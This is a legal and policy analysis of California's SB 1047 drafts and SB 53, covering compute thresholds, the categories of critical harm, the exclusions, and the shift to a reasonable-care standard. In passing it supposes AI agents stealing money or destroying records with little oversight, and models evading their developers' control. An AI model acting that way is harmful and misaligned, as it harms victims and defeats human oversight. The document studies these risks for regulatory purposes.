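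Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. Producing it takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third as many as training on it. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token would need about 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. The developer of the new model could argue that it trained on finished text, as it would on books, and that generating the text was not part of training. This is the more natural reading if the data already existed, but it is weaker if the developer generated the data for that training run.

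Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If training the teacher took 5×10^26 operations and training the student took 5×10^25, the student would not have been a covered model, because it fell below the threshold, or a derivative, because it had its own weights and was not a copy of the teacher. A company could have kept the teacher in-house and sold only the student. It would still have had to assess the teacher before using it to make a commercial product, but no duties would have applied to the student, however much of the teacher's ability it had acquired. Nesov speculated that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from Mythos 5 in this way.

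SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but specifies that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. That settles the main question about reinforcement learning, though the law does not mention synthetic data or distillation. In the bill's findings, the Legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

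It is also unclear how the bill would have treated models that a developer keeps training after release. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this. If a company released a model trained with 7×10^25 operations and later added 4×10^25 more, the total would be 1.1×10^26. On the most natural reading, the improved version would be a covered model if it also passed the cost test, but the pre-training duties would have applied before the first version existed. A developer that expected to keep improving a model would have been wise to meet them from the start.

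### Models trained before 2025

The definition of a covered model had no starting date, so it could have included models fully trained before the bill took effect. By Epoch AI's estimates, no such models were on the market. The difficult cases would have been models nearing completion at the end of 2024.

Grok 3 would probably have been covered. xAI released it in mid-February 2025 and almost certainly began training it in 2024, too early for the pre-training duties to apply. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, not counting any final testing. But if xAI had not used Grok 3 for anything beyond training and testing by January 1, it would have had about six weeks to assess the model for critical harm and put safeguards in place before releasing it publicly.

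The same would have been true of GPT-4.5, released ten days later, if it was above both thresholds. In each case the cost test would have used cloud prices from the start of training in 2024, even though the duties would have begun in 2025.

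## The critical harms the duties were meant to prevent

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to plan for critical harms, test for them, and withhold a model if the risk of such harms was unreasonable. The amount of work this took would therefore have depended on what counted as a critical harm. The bill left problems such as discrimination in hiring and bad legal advice to other laws, though these can also hurt many people.

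The California Legislature's enrolled text listed four categories of critical harm. A harm in any category counted only if a covered model or a derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it.

| Category | Result | The model's part in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Any |
| Cyberattacks | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | Conducting the attacks or giving precise instructions for them |
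| Autonomous conduct | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime for a human |
| Other grave harms | Harm to public safety and security of "comparable severity" | Any |

### What each category required

The weapons category covered only weapons whose creation or use resulted in mass casualties. Financial damage alone did not count. If someone contaminated a port with radioactive material and forced a $5 billion cleanup but injured nobody, the harm would not have qualified. A weapon that police seized before anyone used it would not have qualified either. This second gap matters less than it seems, because most of the duties concerned the risk of critical harm, and a model that had already helped someone build such a weapon would plainly have posed that risk.

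In its cyberattack category, the bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on the Texas power grid would have counted only if it had that effect in California. The other categories had no geographic limit. The bill did not define "precise instructions". General lessons in network security would not have qualified, but a working program that exploits a specific flaw probably would have, since code is a set of precise instructions.

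The third category was aimed at AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. The agent had to be acting with limited human oversight. That clearly includes an agent that works alone for hours and excludes one whose user checks every step, but the bill did not say how to treat an agent whose user approves every step without reading it. The agent's conduct also had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it had to amount to a crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to helping someone else commit one. California puts many securities and drug crimes in other codes, so those would not have counted unless the same conduct also violated the Penal Code.

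It is unclear how a court would have applied the mental part of this test. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital network's records after misreading an instruction. A person who did that on purpose would commit a crime, but a person who did it by honest mistake generally would not. The June draft avoided this problem by referring to a human "with the requisite mental state", which let a court assume the intent and consider only the conduct. The enrolled text dropped those words, so a developer could have argued that software can never meet the test because it has no intentions. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since nothing would then fall within the category, and would have inferred intent from evidence such as the agent's instructions and the warnings it ignored.

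The fourth category could have covered harms that fell just outside the others, such as the contaminated port or a biological weapon that destroyed a harvest. Its wording would have made it difficult for the state to use the bill for unrelated purposes, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's guide feared. The commenter imagined a governor who sees a misleading image online and asks the Attorney General to shut down xAI's Grok. But the harm had to be grave and affect public safety and security, and courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the specific items before it. A more realistic problem was that developers would have had to write a plan for preventing harms that the bill did not name.

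"Mass casualties" appeared in three of the categories and helped set the standard for the fourth, but the bill did not define it. Casualties normally include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency services use "mass casualty incident" for any event with more patients than local responders can handle, which in a rural county might be a dozen. The $500 million alternative suggests a higher number. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023, so $500 million corresponds to about 38 deaths. A court would not have had to reason this way, and a developer could not have known in advance whether 15 deaths would count as mass casualties.

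### How much help counted as "materially enabled"

A model causes the harm if it carries out an attack itself, and may enable the harm if it helps a person carry one out. The word "materially" excludes help that made little difference, but the bill did not specify how much difference was enough.

Calvin tied the phrase to tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Suppose a malicious person modifies a safe covered model to make it highly dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. In that case, Calvin explained, the developer's model did not materially enable the resulting harm.

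The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* concludes that a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. Its writer is not a lawyer but checked the basics with a law professor recommended by one of the bill's sponsors. As a rough guide, the post suggests that if a model halves the cost of making a biological weapon, the harm probably does not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. The harm probably does count if the model cuts the cost by a factor of 100 or gives advice that no human expert would agree to give.

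The first of these examples may set too high a standard. California courts usually ask whether someone's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and whether the same harm would have happened anyway. The answers depend on the actual attacker's circumstances. If a group had $1 million and the weapon would have cost $2 million without the model, the model made the attack possible by halving the cost.

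In the July draft, the main definition covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model. The August amendments added "materially" before "enabled" almost everywhere, but not in the rules for the developer's testing procedure, which had to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission would have had little effect, because a harm was critical only if a model caused or materially enabled it.

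### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covered harm from information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information in public sources other than a covered model or derivative. It applied only to information, so it did not cover harm from actions an agent took on its own.

Commenters on *my takes on sb 1047* disagreed about how much the exclusion for publicly accessible information protected developers. One argued that the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little, so a developer could be liable if its model repeated public information that only specialists know. Another replied that the test was what an ordinary person could access, regardless of what they already knew. Ordinary people can use weaker models to find and explain nearly anything public. On this view, a covered model would almost have to do original intellectual work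 before its developer lost the exclusion.

The second commenter's reading fits the words better, but it has the odd consequence that the exclusion would have grown as models below the bill's thresholds improved, as the Claude models did in 2026. Those models are sources "other than a covered model", and better ones would have made more information available. If one of them gave anyone who asked the instructions for a weapon, a covered model could have given the same instructions and the resulting deaths would not have been a critical harm. However, the weaker model would have to give out the information, and commercial developers generally train their models to refuse such requests.

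The first commenter also thought the rule treated AI developers unfairly, because a popular YouTube teacher of bioengineering is not liable when one of many viewers builds a weapon, but the developer of an equally good AI tutor might be. Another commenter replied that a model gives one-to-one help, more like a private tutor who answers a particular student's questions about a particular weapon. This commenter added that untrained people do not currently watch videos and then carry out large biological attacks. If they began to do so with a model's help, that would be evidence that the model had contributed something.

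The second exclusion was for harm caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm. For example, a chemical plant might connect a covered model to its control system to write shift reports. If an old fault in the control software released a toxic gas, the exclusion would have applied because the model, though part of the combined system, had nothing to do with the release. If the plant had let the model adjust the valves, the exclusion might not have applied.

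The third exclusion removed harms "not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. It is hard to find a case that this exclusion would have decided, because any harm that a model materially enabled was, in a sense, also enabled by the developer's creation of the model. Calvin described the change as a clarification that the bill did not override ordinary tort law, and that is probably all it was. The word "storage" does at least make clear that a developer could not deny responsibility for a harm just because someone had stolen poorly protected weights.

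### Applying the test to examples

Someone asks a covered model how to make a poisonous chemical, receives a procedure that also appears on the first page of search results, and uses it to kill many people. The deaths fit the weapons category, but the first exclusion applies because the procedure was easy for the public to find. The model also probably did not materially enable the deaths, since a web search would have provided the same procedure. The case is harder if the procedure appears only in a specialist archive that an ordinary person would be unlikely to find.

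In one hypothetical case, a novice asks a model for help with a biological weapon. The model combines findings from many obscure virology papers into guidance the novice can follow, and the resulting outbreak causes mass casualties. The developer could argue that the information was public because every paper was. That would have been a serious argument under the July draft, which excluded "publicly accessible" information without specifying to whom it had to be accessible. According to Calvin, the August wording made clear that expert synthesis of this kind was a critical harm.

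The enrolled text supports Calvin if "the information" means the finished guidance rather than each fact in it. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the guidance made a material difference, which would have been much easier to show for a novice than for a trained virologist who could have read the papers without help.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to increase its cash reserves and leaves it alone, and the agent breaks into other firms' accounts and takes $600 million. The agent had limited human oversight and caused a loss of property, and a person who did the same would be guilty of theft. The main doubt is whether stolen money counts as "damage". The bill set a threshold of $500 million "of damage", but its list of qualifying results treated "property damage" and "property loss" as separate things, so a developer could argue that stolen money is lost but not damaged.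 The better reading counts both, because it would make little sense to list property loss as a qualifying result and then leave it out of the total.

If the agent had instead lost $600 million of the company's own money on legal but foolish trades, the loss would not have been a critical harm under this category, because there would have been no crime.

If two million people each lost $300 to scams that used a covered model, the losses would total $600 million. The autonomous-conduct category did not require the damage to come from a single incident, so these losses could be added together. The category would fit if agents chose the victims, talked to them and collected the money with little supervision. If criminals ran everything and used the model only to write messages or imitate voices, it would not fit, and the case would have to rely on the "other grave harms" category. Financial fraud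 fits poorly there because it is not usually considered a threat to public safety. The bill also left open whether losses caused by unrelated gangs could be combined because the gangs had all used the same model.

A commenter on *my takes on sb 1047* raised voice-cloning fraud as a possible $500 million harm. Another replied that a model for this would probably cost less than $100 million to train and so fall outside the bill. That is right about specialized tools. Such tools also help the developers of covered models, because a covered model has not materially enabled the fraud if a cheap tool clones voices just as well.

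### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The central term in the February bill was "hazardous capability", meaning a covered model's ability to be used to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. A model could have a hazardous capability even if nobody ever used it, and even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it. "Critical harm" was the name for the items on the list. The California Legislature's April 16 draft kept the definition of hazardous capability.

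The comparison was with a world that had no covered models at all. If two companies each had a covered model that could help with a weapon, neither could excuse its own by pointing to the other's. The June 5 draft changed this. It compared the model only with a world without non-exempt covered models, so help that was also available from an exempt one no longer counted. (Exempt models were those whose developers had certified that they were not dangerous.)

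The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the concept of hazardous capability later in June for two reasons. The bill alternated between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" and defined the second by referring to the first. The "significantly more difficult" test also left too many harms uncovered. The committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

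The example is weaker than it looks, because one person with a knife would find it very difficult to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a robot that did either would probably have passed the old test. But the committee was right that the test didn't fit well with harms a model causes itself. Wiener and the bill's sponsors had told the committee they meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the exclusion to that.

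The committee acknowledged two flaws in its version of the bill. That version gave advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for online information that originally came from another advanced AI. The July draft addressed the second flaw by requiring a source "other than a covered model", although a web page where someone has posted a model's answer might still count as a separate source.

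The weapons category kept the same wording from February to September. The others changed as follows:

| Text (2024) | Cyberattacks | Autonomous conduct | Harms that did not count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 | At least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage from conduct that would violate the Penal Code | Those not significantly more difficult without a covered model |
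| June 20 | Mass casualties added as an alternative | Mass casualties added; the conduct must be a serious or violent felony | Those from publicly accessible information |
| July 3 | The model must give precise instructions | Limited human oversight; any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, if the source is not a covered model; those from combined software |
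| Enrolled text | The model must conduct the attack or give precise instructions | As on July 3 | Information test tied to an ordinary person; harms not due to the developer's acts added |

The California Legislature's July 3 draft narrowed the cyberattack category so that it covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack but not one that carried out the attack itself. An agent attacking on its own could still have come under the autonomous-conduct category, which applied to models acting with limited human oversight. But neither category would have covered a model that shut down a power grid while a hacker directed it step by step. The August 22 draft closed this gap by adding the word "conducting".

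The July changes mostly broadened the autonomous-conduct category. California's lists of serious and violent felonies consist largely of crimes such as murder, robbery and arson and leave out most theft and fraud, so the $600 million theft and the wave of small frauds probably would not have counted under the June 20 wording. "Limited human oversight" is also easier to meet than "autonomously", which could be read as requiring no human involvement.

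The June rewrite also removed the bill's only measure of how much a model had to contribute to a harm. From then until August, a model only had to "enable" the harm, and the main protection for developers was the exclusion for public information. Adding "materially" in August restored part of the old comparison in vaguer terms. The July draft still required developers to consider whether someone could use their model to create another with "hazardous capabilities", although the bill no longer defined that term.

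SB 53 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a listed crime, such as murder or theft, carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition has no catch-all category, and the single-incident rule would probably exclude the wave of small frauds.

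## The standard of safety, from excluding hazards to reasonable care

The drafts of SB 1047 differed in how sure or how careful a developer had to be, and about what. None of them required developers to make critical harm impossible.

| Text (2024) | Standard | What it applied to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | The model having a hazardous capability or coming close to one; a developer that could exclude this escaped most duties |
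| June 5 | "Reasonable assurance" | The model lacking a hazardous capability, for the same exemption |
| June 20 | "Reasonable assurance" | The developer not producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; no exemption |
| August 19 | "Reasonable care" | Avoiding the production of such a model |

### The positive safety determination

The February draft of SB 1047 would have required developers to decide, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications.

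A developer that could make the determination would have sent its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. It would then have been exempt from writing a protocol, building a shutdown capability, adding safeguards before release and certifying its compliance every year, but it would still have had to report safety incidents. A developer that could not make the determination could have trained the model with those protections in place, tested it afterwards and tried again.

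Nobody can test a model before training it, so the draft let developers claim an exemption by comparing the new model with another. The new model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a positive determination, or than a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted that perhaps three organizations at the frontier would have to protect their models during training and then test them, while other developers could point to a stronger model that had passed and claim the exemption before training. The post expected such claims to be common, since the first models above 10^26 operations probably would not have hazardous capabilities.

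The word "all" made the requirement hard to meet. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance follows its training compute fairly predictably, but that its performance on any one task is less predictable. A developer could therefore be confident that a smaller model would be weaker overall, but still be unable to promise that it would score lower on every test. *Thoughts on SB 1047* suggested relaxing the requirement for this reason.

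A determination did not protect the developer if it was unreasonable, meaning that it was wrong because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. Under the draft, a risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by a body such as the US AI Safety Institute or by a developer of a comparable model, even if that developer had not published its finding. Read literally, this made a company responsible for a danger known only to a competitor, and meant that a determination that was sound before training could become unreasonable months later.

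The March version added some protection for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that made a good-faith error would count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. Because the deadline ran from the end of training rather than the discovery of the error, a developer that learned of its mistake two months after training would have been too late.

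For models without a positive determination, the February draft also prohibited the developer from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the bill's only express ban on starting a training run because of what the model might become. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it in June. In the enrolled text, the corresponding ban applied only to use and release.

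### Why the exemption disappeared

The California Legislature's April 16 draft renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could ignore the exemption and accept the full set of duties. Neither change satisfied the bill's business opponents. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, had argued at the start of April that the certainty needed for a determination was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It also described a catch-22, in which a developer must test a model to learn whether it is safe but may not train the model until it knows.

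The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the second argument misread the bill. The bill required developers to assess whether they could make a positive determination, and developers who could not were still allowed to train their models, subject to the protective duties. The committee thought most developers would be unable to make a positive determination before training.

CalChamber repeated the argument almost word for word in June, using the exemption's new name, and found a more receptive audience. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the objection at length and called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. The committee also reasoned that, because the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some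 of them completely. Its amendments abolished the exemption and required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

CalChamber had complained that developers could not obtain the exemption, but the change removed it instead of making it easier to obtain. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which supported the bill, later added a note regretting the change, because it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

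The committee's argument is also weaker than it looks, because it conceded in its analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. The exemption was the bill's way of releasing developers of harmless models from unnecessary duties. Without it, those developers would have had to continue the audits and yearly filings until a regulator raised the compute threshold, which could not happen before 2027.

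However, developers could grant themselves the exemption without approval from any state body, and a developer that wrongly claimed it would have dropped its safeguards on a model that needed them. That is a good reason to refuse an exemption before training. It is less persuasive after training, when the developer has test results that an auditor could check, and the committee could have kept an exemption at that stage.

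The comparison route no longer worked properly after the California Legislature's June 5 draft. The exemption required lower scores on the benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, but the draft had removed the performance test from that definition, so the bill no longer mentioned any benchmarks. The exemption stayed in the bill for two more weeks.

### Reasonable assurance

"Reasonable assurance" was in the bill from the start, alongside the stricter-sounding test for the determination. The February version required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that the safeguards would prevent critical harm. The June 5 draft also applied the phrase to the exemption and added that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

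Before the June 20 amendments, a developer seeking the exemption had to address whether its model had a dangerous ability. Afterwards, its protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The new test kept the words "reasonable assurance" but was more forgiving, because a model with a dangerous ability could pass if safeguards kept the risk low enough.

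The California Legislature's June and July drafts expressly did not require developers to be certain that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Opponents often described the standard as much harsher than it was. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, listed claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no such use existed. Researchers at Caltech rightly called such confidence virtually impossible.

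However, the definition had a weakness. It said certainty was not required but set no minimum level of confidence, so a developer could not tell from the bill whether it needed to be 60 percent confident or 99 percent. A court might have borrowed from other fields that use the phrase. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and US nuclear regulators ask for reasonable assurance that a plant adequately protects the public. But both fields have long records of failures to learn from, which AI developers did not have for critical harms.

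### Reasonable care in negligence law

The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a standard that California already applied to almost everyone. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, except to the extent that the injured person was also at fault. Ordinary care means the same thing as reasonable care, which the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation.

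The same summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is accurate but not much help. Negligence law gives the idea more content by comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it. Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known version in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 federal case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if

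B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. California juries do not calculate this. They decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula describes the considerations that should lead them to an answer.

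Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on expert testing and better filters before releasing a model. It estimates that this would reduce the chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13 million, which puts the loss from the attack at $130 billion. Reducing its probability by 2 in 10,000 is therefore worth $26 million, more than the $10 million cost, so reasonable care requires the testing and filters. Removing the remaining risk would be worth only $13 million, so if doing so would cost another $30 million, the developer may stop.

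The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the probabilities. In practice, nobody has a record of past AI-enabled attacks to estimate them from, and well-informed people's estimates could differ by a factor of thousands. The table shows what a precaution is worth for different harms and different reductions in their probability.

| Harm | Reduced by 1 in 1,000 | Reduced by 1 in 100,000 | Reduced by 1 in 10 million |
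| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million of damage | $500,000 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 million | $1.3 million | $13,000 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 billion | $130 million | $1.3 million |

For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the $10 million precaution is either clearly required or a waste of money, depending on which column is right. For the smallest financial loss that could count as a critical harm, the precaution is worth buying only if it cuts the probability of the loss by at least 2 percentage points. For a million deaths, a reduction of 1 in 1.3 million is enough to justify it.

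With harms that large, a developer applying the formula may also find that it should not release the model. If withholding a model would cost $5 billion in lost profits and other benefits, and releasing it would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, the expected loss from release is $13 billion and the developer should withhold it. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the developer may release it. No test available in 2024 could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

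A later analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

If nobody knew the probability of harm, a court would ask what the developer did to find out. A company that never tested its model for help with biological weapons could not defend itself by saying it had no evidence of danger, because a reasonable company would have looked. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes this as a large part of how the bill would work, since a developer could use careful testing as a defense and careless testing would count against it. The approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a developer looked carefully, found conflicting evidence and had to decide what to do. A jury would judge that decision after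 the attack, and hindsight would make even a risk of 1 in 10,000 seem large.

### The four factors

The California Legislature's enrolled text named four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, in section 22606(b):

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of other companies with similarly powerful models, both as written and as carried out;
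4. how well and how rigorously it looked into, recorded, assessed and managed its model's risks of critical harm.

All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's protocol would not by itself have decided a case.

Most of the content of the factors dates from February, although Calvin presented them as an August addition. The first draft required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, and gave it five factors to consider. These included how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with other developers' policies, and how carefully the developer had measured its model's risks. The August text moved the factors into the law itself, for use in cases brought by the Attorney General. It dropped one useful element, which was whether following the protocol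 might plausibly have prevented the particular harm.

Three of the four factors concern the protocol, and they can conflict. Suppose one company promises 20 weeks of testing and completes 15, while another promises two weeks and completes both. The second company followed its protocol more faithfully, but the first did better on quality and probably on rigor. A court could reasonably find that the first company took more care overall. That company would still have broken the separate duty to implement its protocol as written, so the bill gave cautious developers some reason to promise less than they hoped to do.

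The list in section 22606(b) included neither the cost of precautions nor the benefits of the model, so it left out the left side of Hand's formula. A developer could still have raised both, because the list was not exhaustive and both are part of what reasonable care means.

### Whether following industry custom is enough

Under the third factor, a developer could argue that it did what other developers do. Courts give that argument some weight, since a common practice is usually workable and affordable, but they do not treat it as decisive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied working receivers at the time. Hand, writing for the court, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under California's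 standard jury instructions, too, custom is evidence of reasonable care, but following it does not excuse unreasonable conduct.

Industry custom warrants more caution than usual in frontier AI. Only a handful of companies could have trained a covered model, so each company's own conduct would have made up a large part of the custom. If competition led them all to shorten their testing in the same year, every protocol would still have been "comparable". The comparison would have worked better against a developer that had clearly fallen behind the rest.

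Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal, state and independent standards bodies, but they would not have had to follow them. A developer could have read the guidance, recorded why it disagreed and taken a different approach, although it would have needed a good explanation if the guidance had turned out to be right.

The February draft was far stricter. It required a developer without a positive determination to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices, relevant standards and practices generally recognized by experts in universities and nonprofits. CalChamber's coalition objected that nobody knew what would qualify, and the Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the language was arguably too vague. The requirement was also unworkable if two respected bodies gave conflicting advice. The April 16 draft narrowed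 the list of covered guidance, and in June the Assembly privacy committee replaced "implement" with "consider".

### How much the August change mattered

According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article from an association of privacy professionals that cited TechCrunch, many of the August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic. Brookings thought the misleading claims about certainty had probably contributed to the change of standard as well. The main differences from the July draft are these:

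| Subject | July 3 | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol | Provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce an unreasonably risky model | Specifies protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Testing | Tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the risk is not unreasonable | A procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the risk is unreasonable |
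| Safeguards before use | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| Tracing the model's actions | Ensure this, to the extent reasonably possible | Take reasonable care to ensure this, to the extent reasonably possible |

Calvin said the change clarified the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk, since models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings judged that the old standard had probably required more care and confidence, but that courts had hundreds of years of precedent for the new one. The change likely weakened the safety requirement but made it easier to predict how courts would apply it.

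Brookings has the stronger argument. Assurance depends on how confident the developer can be in the outcome, while care depends on how it behaves, so a developer with poor evidence could meet the care standard without meeting the assurance standard. For example, a developer might run every known test and still be unable to tell whether strangers could fine-tune its model to give advice on weapons. Under the July version, it could not have written a valid protocol, because no tests existed that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives, and without a protocol it could not have begun training. Under the enrolled text, it could have gone ahead because it had taken reasonable care to evaluate the risk.

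Open-weight developers therefore had the most to gain from the new standard, but they could still be held liable. Brookings noted that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions.

The sponsors' description is fair to the extent that the July standard was already modest. It required only reasonable assurance that the risk was not unreasonable, and it expressly did not require certainty. The August amendments also kept the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the ban did not mention reasonable care. As the ban was worded, a developer could have taken every sensible precaution and still have broken it. A court would probably have read it less strictly, judging the risk by what a reasonable developer would have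 known at the time, as negligence law does.

The reasonable care standard also added less legal certainty than its age suggests. Centuries of cases about carts, barges and surgeons show which questions a court will ask, but not how many weeks of testing are enough. The August amendments also made the bill rely more on reasonableness. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April that this concept, though common in tort law, already appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret.

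### Whether the bill added anything to existing tort duties

The bill's supporters often answered that it added very little. The *Section-By-Section Summary* explained that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and that SB 1047 made this obligation clearer. Brookings agreed that the bill "largely clarifies" what reasonable care means for frontier developers. The wording of the protocol clause fits this view, since it refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" an unreasonably risky model as if the duty already existed, and no other clause creates it in quite those terms.

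Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people liable for injuries they carelessly cause, so a developer that carelessly trains a dangerous model owes no damages if no injury results. SB 1047 would have made the carelessness itself a violation, and as Mowshowitz noted, the state could have sought an injunction against a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Many of the bill's other duties have no counterpart in tort law, since a company can be careful without publishing a safety plan, hiring an auditor or reporting an incident within 72 hours.

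Existing tort law was also less certain to cover the harms in the bill than supporters implied. Most of the scenarios involve a criminal who misuses the model. California courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, though they are more willing when the first party's own conduct increased the danger. In 2024 they had not settled how this applied to AI developers. Negligence claims for purely economic losses can also fail. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Claims over a cyberattack that cost companies $500 million in lost sales but damaged no property might have failed for the same reason. SB 1047 would have given developers an express duty to guard against both kinds of harm.

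Private lawsuits could also have become easier. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. This presumption could have helped plaintiffs who sued over the bill's specific duties. For example, if a developer had never built a shutdown capability and a runaway agent injured someone as a result, the victim could have pointed to the missing capability without having to prove that a reasonable company would have built one. The presumption would have added nothing where the bill required only reasonable care, because proving a violation would already have required proving carelessness.

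Under section 22608, the bill's duties would have applied in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that met every requirement of the bill could still have lost an ordinary negligence case. The supporters' answer is close to right about the words "reasonable care", which would have added little to what section 1714, read carefully, already required of developers. It is wrong about the bill as a whole, because the state could have enforced that duty before anyone was hurt, and developers would have had to write down in advance what they thought it required.

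## The written safety and security protocol required before training

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against attackers and write a safety and security protocol to govern the model from then on. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill left the methods to developers, including how to achieve adequate cybersecurity. Developers would therefore have written, in their own protocols, much of what an auditor or a court could later have held them to.

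### Protecting the model from attackers

The California Legislature's enrolled text required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". Administrative protections include background checks and rules about who may approve access, technical ones include encryption, and physical ones include locks and guards at the data center. The protections had to prevent unauthorized access, such as an outsider copying the weights; misuse, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack; and unsafe post-training modifications, such as an employee removing the model's refusals.

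The duty would have begun before training because a model can be worth stealing before it is finished. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run, and a copy from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the final model.

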